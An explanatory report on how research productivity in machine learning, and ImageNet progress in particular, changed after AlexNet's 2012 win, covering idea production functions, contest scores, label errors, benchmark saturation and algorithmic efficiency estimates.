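# How quickly research productivity in machine learning fell after the 2012 deep learning breakthrough

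## What is research productivity, and what changed in 2012?

Research productivity is the amount of progress that a given amount of research effort yields. Economists use it to judge whether new ideas are getting harder to find. If twice as many people work on a technology but it improves at the same pace, research productivity has halved. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, is an unusual case because its researchers changed methods so abruptly. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, whose connections adjust during training; in a deep one, the units sit in many layers. Within two years nearly every team in that contest used deep neural networks. Researchers suddenly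 had many untried ideas, and far more people joined the field to try them.

### ImageNet and its contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by the contest's organisers, reports that the collection held about 14.2 million photographs under 21,841 headings by August 2014. The headings came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The pictures came from search engines, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace confirmed what each one showed.

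The yearly contest began in 2010 and used a fixed subset of the collection. From 2012 that subset had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. Every team could train on these images and then labelled 100,000 test images whose correct labels the organisers withheld. The main score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. Allowing five guesses made sense because each image had only one official label, and a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The contest ran until 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task, "its job as a benchmark essentially done" (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

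Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, its top-5 error was 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The 2011 winner had scored 25.8 percent, so the older methods seem to have made no progress in a year, though the 2012 task may well have been harder because the organisers had replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. That change doesn't explain the gap of almost ten points between AlexNet and the runner-up, because both were tested on identical images.

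### Why the switch looks like a reset

Before 2012 most image-recognition programs relied on features that people had designed by hand, such as counts of edge directions in a patch of the picture. These methods were yielding little further progress. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, described progress in 2010–2012 on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark than ImageNet, as slow, with small gains from combining several systems or varying successful ones. Their deep network beat the previous best score on the same task, finding objects in a scene, by more than 30 percent in relative terms. Part of that gain came from extra data, since the network had first trained on ImageNet, but the result settled a dispute over whether AlexNet's success would carry over to other tasks.

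Progress also sped up on a second PASCAL task, naming what an image contains. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) reports that the score on the task's 2007 edition rose from 54.5 in 2008 to 61.7 in 2010 with hand-designed features. Deep networks raised it to 73.4 in late 2013 and 82.4 in 2014. That last nine-point gain took less than a year, compared with two years for the seven-point gain from hand-designed features.

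Researchers had used convolutional networks, the type to which AlexNet belongs, heavily in the 1990s and then dropped them for other methods. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three pioneers of deep learning, who wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" these networks until the 2012 contest. AlexNet combined the old design with a million labelled images, fast graphics processors and a few newer training tricks. It gave the field a demonstration more than a new idea. That demonstration was a reset because easy gains had been running short, and it made many follow-up ideas worth trying. These included making the networks deeper, averaging several of them, and using them to locate objects as well as name them. Contest teams had tried all three by 2014.

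Other researchers quickly took up deep learning. Russakovsky and colleagues list six teams in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, only one of which used deep learning. They list 24 teams in 2013, most of which used deep networks, and 36 in 2014.

Outside the contest, the change took longer. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. They treat 2013 as the first year of the new era because deep learning's advocates founded their own conference that year. Researchers who had succeeded with older methods were slower than others to move to deep learning. Any average over the whole field in those years therefore mixes people working on deep learning with people still using older methods, and the date of the reset is clearer for image recognition than for machine learning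 as a whole.

### Output divided by effort

The standard definition of research productivity comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who studied fields such as computer chips, crops and medicine. They divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers who produced that growth:

research productivity = (growth rate of A) ÷ I

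Here A is the level of the technology, however one measures it, and I is the research input. The numerator is a rate of proportional growth, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 transistors on a chip counts as much as going from one million to two million. By this definition, a fixed team that adds the same absolute amount every year has falling productivity, because each addition is a smaller percentage of the existing level. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that in some ways a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

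To see how the ratio behaves, suppose a technology improves by 30 percent every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years.

| Year | Researchers | Level of technology | Growth per year | Growth per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.7 | 30% | 15 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2.9 | 30% | 7.5 points |
| 6 | 8,000 | 4.8 | 30% | 3.8 points |
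| 8 | 16,000 | 8.2 | 30% | 1.9 points |

Research productivity halves every two years, so after eight years it is one-sixteenth of its starting value. But the technology is by then eight times better and still improving at the old pace, so a customer would notice nothing wrong. In this literature, "decline" means fewer gains per researcher. Total progress may be slow, steady or very fast.

The denominator of the ratio is harder to measure than the numerator. Bloom and colleagues usually divide research spending by the wage of educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a field expands by taking on less able people, they get less weight because they are paid less. Studies of machine learning often count researchers instead. For example, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,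 bases its computer vision estimates on the number of distinct authors publishing relevant work. This method gives a student publishing a first paper the same weight as a veteran publishing a fiftieth, so if newcomers are less productive, ideas will appear to be getting harder to find.

Estimates of research productivity also depend on which researchers are counted. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that in a new field a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. The contest is a small but extreme example. Between 2012 and 2013, the number of teams rose fourfold to 24, while the number using deep learning rose from one to most of those 24. Dividing the same progress by the number of deep learning teams therefore gives a much larger fall in productivity than dividing it by the number of all teams. Erdil and colleagues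 also point out that a count of researchers leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which contributes to progress too.

### The idea production function

Dividing output by input shows that productivity fell. It does not show why. For that, economists use an idea production function, an equation that links a technology's growth to the research input and to the level the technology has already reached. The usual form goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

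growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall scale. The other two Greek letters represent two different reasons a researcher might achieve less than a predecessor did.

Lambda (λ) measures the effect of crowding among researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is below 1, the pace less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because they reasoned that duplication should matter less when research grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. That reasoning is weaker for machine learning after 2012, because the field grew rapidly and many of the newcomers were working on variants of the same network.

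Beta (β) measures depletion over time, net of the help that earlier discoveries give later ones, an effect known as standing on shoulders. When β is above zero, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to find. The balance between help and depletion is easier to see in absolute amounts. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A shows that the amount research adds each year is proportional to A^(1−β). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this form. When β is between 0 and 1, past progress raises the absolute amount that a researcher adds, though not by enough to keep percentage growth constant, and when β is above 1, past progress reduces that amount.

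The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If the technology grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must also stay constant, so the drag from a rising A must exactly offset the push from a rising I. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I, which means A grows r times as fast as I. Equivalently, a lasting one percent rise in research input eventually improves the technology by r percent.

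In the invented example, the technology grows at 26 percent a year and the research input at 35 percent, both continuously compounded, so r is about 0.76. With λ at 1, β is then about 1.3. If the technology instead doubled every year while the number of researchers still doubled every two, growth per researcher would again halve every two years, but r would be 2. The rate at which productivity falls and the returns to research effort are therefore separate quantities, and an estimate of one cannot be used as an estimate of the other.

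Progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The researchers are AI programs that each write one paper a month, and their number doubles whenever the software's efficiency doubles. The first doubling requires two papers, which take one researcher two months. The second requires three papers, but two researchers now share the work and finish in six weeks.

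### What a reset could change

The equation has no term for an event like AlexNet. It describes how researchers use up one set of ideas, with fixed values of θ, β and λ. Forethought's 2025 model of AI progress also explicitly leaves out radical paradigm shifts. A reset therefore has to be modelled as a change in the constants, and it matters a good deal which of them changes.

The simplest possibility is a jump in the level of productivity. If a breakthrough in the invented field multiplies θ by four overnight and leaves β, λ and r unchanged, progress immediately runs at four times its old rate. But faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Two years later, with twice as many researchers, progress is down to 1.6 times the old rate, and gains per researcher are a fifth of what they were just after the breakthrough. Without the breakthrough, they would only have halved over those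 two years. In the long run, progress returns to 30 percent a year and productivity again halves every two years, but the technology remains about 2.9 times better than it would otherwise have been.

So we should expect a steep fall after 2012 even if deep learning only raised the level. By itself, such a fall is poor evidence that research in the new paradigm yields less than research in the old one.

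The speed of the decline can also change with how quickly researchers enter the field. If success draws them in faster than before, the larger workforce makes faster progress and uses up the available ideas sooner, so output per researcher falls more quickly even if β and λ stay the same.

Of these possibilities, a change in r would matter most and is the hardest to detect. Deep networks might have offered a richer supply of follow-up ideas than hand-designed features did, which would mean a lower β, or let more people work at once without getting in each other's way, which would mean a higher λ. Either would raise the rate of progress that a growing research community can sustain indefinitely. Distinguishing a change in r from a jump in level requires data on both research input and technology until after the initial burst has faded, and a few years of contest results may not be enough.

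The equation also requires a measure of A that can keep growing. Erdil and colleagues recommend it only where exponential growth in research should eventually produce exponential growth in the technology, and they note that a raw score may need converting before it fits. Unconverted ImageNet accuracy does not meet this condition, because it cannot exceed 100 percent and its growth must therefore fall towards zero however many good ideas remain.

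## How quickly did accuracy on ImageNet level off?

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 16.4 percent in 2012 to 2.3 percent in 2017, and nine-tenths of that drop came in the first three years. The date of the slowdown depends on how one measures each year's gain. The gain in percentage points halved in 2013, the year after AlexNet, but the gain as a share of the remaining errors stayed large through 2015 and then dropped. Many of the test photographs are also mislabeled, which complicates both measures because even a perfectly accurate program could not score 100 percent.

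### The winning scores

The errors below for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for the last three contests come from ImageNet's official results. The contest's closing presentation, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), has the same series in rounded figures. The other columns are calculated from the unrounded errors.

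| Year | Winning top-5 error | Gain in percentage points | Share of mistakes removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% | 0.62 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% | 0.29 |

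The first two gains are approximate because the organisers changed some of the 1,000 classes before each of those contests, including 321 before the 2011 contest. After that the data stayed the same.

Log-odds, in the last column, are the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. A program that is right half the time has log-odds of 0. At 90 percent accuracy, it gets nine answers right for each one wrong, and its log-odds are 2.2. At 99 percent, they are 4.6. Log-odds can rise without limit, so they suit an idea production function better than accuracy does.

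Between 2012 and 2015 the error fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points a year. Over the next two years it fell by 0.7 points a year, a slowdown of about 85 percent. The slowdown is much milder as a share of the remaining mistakes, of which researchers removed about 40 percent a year up to 2015 and about 21 percent a year afterwards. Halving the error took 16 months at the earlier pace and would have taken three years at the later pace.

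Much of the decline in yearly gains, measured in percentage points, occurred because there were fewer errors left to remove. If researchers had removed 30 percent of the remaining errors every year after 2012, the error rate would have dropped by 4.9 points in the first year, 3.4 in the second and only 1.2 in the fifth. Yearly progress would have fallen by three-quarters in points but stayed constant as a share of the remaining errors. Gains in points could not have stayed steady for long, because at the 2013 pace the error rate would have reached zero in 2016.

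The slowdown appears at the same date in the log-odds column as in the proportional one, because once mistakes are rare, the number of right answers hardly changes from year to year. Nearly all the change in the ratio of right to wrong answers then comes from the number of wrong answers. Neither scale is the only correct one, but percentage points are a poor guide to research productivity here. The drop after 2015 is harder to dismiss, since it appears on every scale.

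### Did the contest simply run out of room?

Progress also slowed in object detection, another of the contest's tasks, which had much more room for improvement than classification. Programs had to find every object from 200 classes in a picture and draw a box around each. The score, called mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards programs that find the objects without raising false alarms. The winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014 and 62.1 in 2015, but then only to 66.3 in 2016 and 73.2 in 2017. The yearly gain fell from 18 points to 4 when the score was only 62, so a shortage of mistakes left to remove, which might explain the drop in classification, can hardly explain this one. On the log-odds scale, the last two gains, 0.18 and 0.33, are very close to those in classification.

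Progress slowed at the same time in localisation, where programs name an image's main object and draw a box around it. The winning error rate fell by 64 percent in 2015, then by 15 percent in 2016 and 19 percent in 2017.

A Microsoft team won all three tasks in 2015 with a design called ResNet, which lets signals skip past groups of layers. This made it practical to train networks more than 100 layers deep. Part of the slowdown may therefore be a return to normal after one exceptional idea. Two contests are very little evidence for a trend, especially as 2017 was better than 2016 on all three tasks.

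The contest also absorbed more work as time went on. Park and colleagues count 29 entries in 2012, 81 in 2013, 123 in 2014, 157 in 2015, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017. Dividing each year's log-odds gain in classification by the number of entries gives the following:

| Year | Log-odds gain per 100 entries |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.0 |
| 2013 | 0.5 |
| 2014 | 0.5 |
| 2015 | 0.4 |
| 2016 | 0.1 |
| 2017 | 0.3 |

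By this count, research productivity fell by three-quarters in a single year, held roughly steady while ideas such as ResNet arrived, and fell again in 2016. The count is very crude, because it includes entries for every task, including detection from 2013 and video from 2015, and many teams submitted several. It also leaves out people who worked on ImageNet without entering the contest. Still, it suggests that productivity began falling well before accuracy levelled off.

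### First guesses, from AlexNet to 2026

After the contest ended, researchers kept reporting results on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a separate set whose labels are public. The usual score became top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a program's first guess matches the official label. AlexNet's contest entry, which averaged the answers of five networks, scored about 62 percent on this measure. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a public list of results, shows scores of 88.4 percent from November 2019, 90.2 percent from March 2020 and 91.0 percent from May 2022. The last of these, by Google's network CoCa, still ranked first on a similar list, CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), as of its latest update in May 2026. Such lists can miss results, but a record lasting four years in a field this busy is a strong sign that accuracy has levelled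 off.

Top-1 accuracy began to level off around 2020, later than the contest scores did. The top-1 error fell by about 15 percent a year from 2012 to late 2019, and by another 15 percent in the next four months. Over the 26 months after that, it fell by only 8 percent in total.

Even top-5 error kept falling after the contest ended. The best top-5 accuracy that OpenCodePapers lists is 99.02 percent, from November 2021, which is an error of about 1 percent. Compared with the 2017 contest result, this means the error rate fell by about 17 percent a year, only slightly slower than in the contest's last two years. The comparison is rough because the two results were measured on different images.

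More data and larger networks also account for some of the later progress. The contest's main track barred outside images, but many of the best later networks trained on large outside collections. CoCa has 2.1 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as AlexNet. Higher record accuracy can therefore reflect greater spending as well as better ideas, so some researchers instead track the computing power needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

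### The human score

Writers often treat ImageNet as solved once models matched the human error rate of about 5 percent. That figure comes from a small experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the contest. A person looked at a test photograph beside a list of the 1,000 classes, each with 13 example pictures, and chose five labels. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know that the right class was on the list, so the researchers relied on two trained people. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at roughly one a minute and got 5.1 percent wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong.

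"Human-level performance" on ImageNet is thus the score of one well-practised person. That person was tested on 1,500 images, so from chance alone their true error could be anywhere between about 4 and 6 percent. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error of 4.94 percent, the first published result below the human score of 5.1 percent. The margin was far smaller than the uncertainty in the human score, and the paper cautions that the result does not show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with passing the human score first, but ResNet passed it later that year, by a wider margin, with an error of 3.57 percent.

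Networks still had room to improve after their error fell below 5 percent, and they kept improving, because it was possible to do better than the human score. About 37 percent of the better annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24 percent came from overlooking a class. A network trained on over a thousand pictures of each class has much less trouble with either. On the 204 images that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4 percent.

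### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The labels set a firmer limit on measured accuracy. Russakovsky and colleagues considered them very clean, having found only 5 wrong labels among 1,500 test images, or 0.3 percent. Later checks of the validation set found far more errors. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6 percent of its labels were wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 12 percent after seven trained annotators went through the whole set again. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), a smaller check covering 625 classes, found several valid labels for about 40 percent of images and none for about 5 percent.

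Part of the gap between 0.3 and 12 percent comes from stricter standards. Volkov and colleagues rewrote some class definitions, and they identified the species of one snake by tracing its photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The organisers seem to have found their five wrong labels while reviewing the mistakes of one person and one program. That method misses any wrong label that both of them matched.

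If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, a program that correctly named an object in every photograph could score at most 88 percent. CoCa scores 91 percent, so at least three points of its score must come from agreeing with wrong labels, provided the new annotations are right. This is probably because the training labels came from the same process and contain many of the same mistakes. If the official labels regularly confuse two species of snake, a network can learn the confusion. It can also learn which of several objects in a picture the label tends to name. Volkov and colleagues say the choice of object usually depends on the search query that found the picture, and the labeled object often isn't the most prominent one.

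The corrected labels support this reading. They raised the scores of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percent, but raised those of multimodal language models, chatbot-style systems that accept images and text, by 5 to 6 percent. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports gains of up to 10.8 percent for such models. Systems with less training on ImageNet's own labels had lost more points because of quirks in those labels. Lucas Beyer and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in their 2020 paper *Are we done with ImageNet?* They collected new labels for the validation set and found that recent gains were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels.

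Cleaner labels also leave less room for improvement. Peychev, Müller and colleagues note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models already exceed 95 percent accuracy on newer sets of labels. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models and found that nearly half were not mistakes. However, around 40 percent were plainly wrong to a human reviewer, so the best models had not mastered the task.

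Wrong labels affect top-5 scores less, because five guesses can cover several objects and a likely mislabelling too. Later networks brought the top-5 error down to about 1 percent, so wrong labels can't have caused much more than one point of unavoidable error. Subtracting a full point from every contest result makes the slowdown milder but does not eliminate it. By that measure, researchers removed 55 percent of the avoidable errors in 2015, 22 percent in 2016 and 37 percent in 2017.

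Chance matters less for the yearly gains than for the ranking of teams. The winner beat the next team by 14 images out of 100,000 in 2015 and by 40 in 2016. At those error rates, chance can easily move a score by 100 images, so the order of the top two teams meant little. The margin widened to 230 in 2017, compared with nearly 10,000 for AlexNet. The improvements of 0.6 and 0.7 points from one year's winner to the next were about 600 and 700 images, too many to attribute to chance.

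### New photographs

The scores were also suspect because researchers had spent years choosing designs by testing them on the same images, which might have led to programs that worked well on those images and few others. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in 2019 by collecting new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

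Accuracy apparently fell because the new photographs were somewhat harder. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and each point a model had gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. Later models therefore tended to lose slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test.

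This is good evidence that the gains in the years after AlexNet were real. But it covers only models that existed by 2019, so it doesn't show whether the last few points of improvement were real too. The labelling problem also remains. Volkov and colleagues found that the new set uses ImageNet's classes and has similar faults at a similar rate.

The techniques behind the early gains also proved useful elsewhere. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) names two that researchers adopted because they worked on ImageNet. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any one part, and batch normalisation keeps the signals between layers on a steady scale. Both became standard tools in deep learning, which is probably not true of the changes behind a later gain such as 90.9 to 91.0 percent.

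### How ImageNet compares with other benchmarks

Many benchmarks have flattened faster than ImageNet. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collects results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with enough data to sort 1,079 progress curves by shape. About 43 percent showed fairly steady growth, 35 percent came close to their highest value early and then barely moved, and 22 percent were flat for a time before a late jump.

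The study uses ImageNet as its example of steady growth. Researchers were still setting records for top-1 accuracy in 2022, five years after the organisers retired the contest. The study also shows that a flat curve is weak evidence of exhausted ideas, because researchers may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, got stuck, or lost interest. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates.

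Language models have also saturated many of their benchmarks quickly. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the maximum and too close to tell apart. Their index runs from 0 to 1, and is near 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is small relative to the uncertainty in that gap. By this index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The share was 43 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent among those over five years old, though the difference could be chance. ImageNet's contest lasted seven years, five of them after AlexNet, which is long by comparison.

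The index depends heavily on how test items are counted. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items so that very large tests do not dominate the results. For ImageNet's validation set, that means treating 50,000 images as if they were 224. The five best scores on the OpenCodePapers list then give an index of about 0.92, or very high saturation. If all 50,000 images are counted, the index is practically zero, because the gap between 91.0 and 90.2 percent is too large to be chance. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of counting every item, about four-fifths of the 60 benchmarks moved into a different category, although their order stayed much the same. The finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated is therefore less secure than the finding that older and smaller tests tend to be worse at separating the best models.

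## Did better methods stop coming when accuracy levelled off?

Better methods kept coming for years after ImageNet accuracy began to level off. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the computing power it used in 2012, and efficiency improved about as quickly after 2015 as before. But most of the ideas behind those gains date from 2014 and 2015, and later accuracy records relied heavily on larger datasets and more computing power. Easy ideas for raising accuracy seem to have run low around 2016, about four years after AlexNet.

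### Measuring progress without a ceiling

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers pick a score that an old program achieved, train newer programs until they reach it, and count the arithmetic operations each one used. If a newer program needs half as many, efficiency has doubled. Unlike accuracy, efficiency has no upper limit, so it suits an idea production function much better. It also doesn't rise when a program scores higher only because it used more computing power.

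Hernandez and Brown (2020), of the AI company OpenAI, applied this method to ImageNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent, the score of a single AlexNet they had retrained without the averaging used in the contest entry. They trained public versions of more than a dozen later networks with little tuning. For each network, they multiplied the arithmetic per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set needed to reach the target.

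The total fell 44-fold in seven years, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance every two years, would have cut the cost only 11-fold. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of record results, gives the dates of the networks that held the efficiency record:

| Network | Date | Efficiency relative to AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
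|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3-fold in 27 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 2.6-fold in 31 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 | 1.9-fold in 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 | 1.2-fold in 12 months |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44 | 1.8-fold in 11 months |

These networks saved computing power in different ways. GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but reached the target in 8 passes, compared with AlexNet's 90. ShuffleNet needed 24 passes, but each took less than a fifth of the arithmetic of an AlexNet pass. EfficientNet needed only 4 passes, each with half of AlexNet's arithmetic.

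### Did the pace slow after 2015?

Six points are very few for detecting a change of pace, and none of them falls between September 2014 and April 2017. The answer depends on where one divides the series:

| Dividing date | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 (GoogLeNet) | 13 months | 17 months |
| End of 2015 | 20 months | 12 months |
| July 2017 (ShuffleNet) | 14 months | 21 months |

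Dividing the series at the end of 2015 makes progress appear to speed up, but only because no network on the list beat GoogLeNet until 2017. ResNet, the design that swept the 2015 contest, was that year's biggest advance in accuracy, but the version Hernandez and Brown tested, ResNet-50, needed almost twice as much computing power as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's score.

The apparent slowdown after GoogLeNet is just as fragile. AlexNet needed 90 passes to reach its final score but was within 0.3 points of it after 62. Hernandez and Brown note that stopping there would reduce the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The doubling time before GoogLeNet would then be about 18 months, slightly longer than the 17 months afterwards.

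The remaining hint of a slowdown comes after mid-2017. Efficiency grew 2.1-fold between ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, compared with the 2.7-fold growth expected from a constant 16-month doubling time. This shortfall is too small to mean much, because one change in how the size of training steps shrank over time often altered a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

A harder target gives a more direct test of whether methods kept improving after 2015. EfficientNet matched ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9 percent with a tenth of the computing power, and Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time for efficiency at 17 months. Counting from December 2015, when the ResNet paper appeared, would shorten it to 12 or 13 months. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two models' computing totals on OpenAI's list differ by a factor of 23, not the stated 10. But whether the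 gain was tenfold or 23-fold, efficiency kept improving quickly while the contest scores levelled off.

Hernandez and Brown suggested that progress would clearly have slowed if algorithmic efficiency doubled only every five years. Progress up to 2019 was several times faster than that, though gains per researcher may still have fallen.

### A second estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, reached a faster estimate without retraining anything. They collected the reported accuracy, computing power and training images of about a hundred vision models, then fitted an equation that separates the effect of better methods from the effect of more resources. Leaving out random error, it is:

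top-1 accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computing power)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images)

S is the logistic function, which converts log-odds back into a share between 0 and 1. Computing power and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The equation gives AlexNet a score of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61 percent, which is close to its actual score. A 2022 network with the same computing power and images would score about 81 percent, entirely because of better methods.

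The doubling time follows from the numbers in the second line. Doubling the computing power raises C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, while a year of better methods raises it by 0.159. Eight months of better methods therefore raises C as much as doubling the computing power. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data, the average was nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. Across that interval, efficiency growth ranges from tenfold a year to about 40 percent a year. Forecasters still use the central estimate, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes among four measures of efficiency progress.

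The equation cannot show whether progress slowed during the decade, because it has a single yearly rate of improvement for the whole period. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a single rate because they had too few models, most of them from the later years, to estimate one for each year. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

In their results, better methods account for 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only about a third of the improvement from ResNet-50 to the large networks of 2020 and later. This is not evidence of a slowdown. Since the equation assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, their falling share must reflect larger contributions from computing power and data.

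### Why nine months and not sixteen?

Chance could explain the whole difference, since 16 months is well inside the interval from 4 to 25. Erdil and Besiroglu also give two reasons to expect a real difference, but neither is very convincing.

They argue that AlexNet's score is too easy a target, because early networks could reach a low score with somewhat more computing power but might never have reached a high one, however much computing power they used. The fitted equation implies that a 2012 network trained only on ImageNet could never have passed about 86 percent. But the choice of target makes a large difference only near the highest accuracy levels. The equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months for the computing power needed to reach 60 percent accuracy, 6.7 months for 80 percent and 0.7 months for 88 percent. The easy target therefore explains little of the gap between the nine-month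 and sixteen-month estimates. Hernandez and Brown also found almost the same pace for ResNet-50's score as for AlexNet's.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that retraining old networks with modern software gives those networks an unfair advantage. This is partly right, since the retrained AlexNet probably started from better initial settings than the original. But they mainly mention faster software libraries, which mostly do the same arithmetic in less time. Hernandez and Brown measured the amount of arithmetic, so the time saved doesn't affect their results.

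The two studies also measured different things. Hernandez and Brown tracked the network that needed the least compute to match AlexNet at each date, and their last record holder, EfficientNet, came from an automated search for good designs. Erdil and Besiroglu left out search-built networks and estimated how published models improved on average. Many of those models were far larger than AlexNet, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. If vision methods behave similarly, a study that tests everything at AlexNet's level will find slower progress than one that includes large networks.

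A third estimate falls between the two. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) added a time trend to its analysis of ImageNet results and found that three years of better methods were worth a tenfold increase in computing power, equivalent to doubling it about every 11 months. This only weakly supports the nine-month figure, because Erdil and Besiroglu built on the same dataset.

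### What kept the accuracy record moving?

Much of the later progress in accuracy came from more data and computing power. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics processors. In 2019 Noisy Student, which scored 88.4 percent, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. Thompson and colleagues found that, across published models, computing power rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much computing power.

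Larger datasets also clearly improved accuracy, though they required more computing power. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images from Google's private collection. The best one scored 90.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 86.8 percent for the best NFNet trained only on ImageNet. The NFNet design dates from 2021, so the extra 3.6 points came mostly from more data and computing power.

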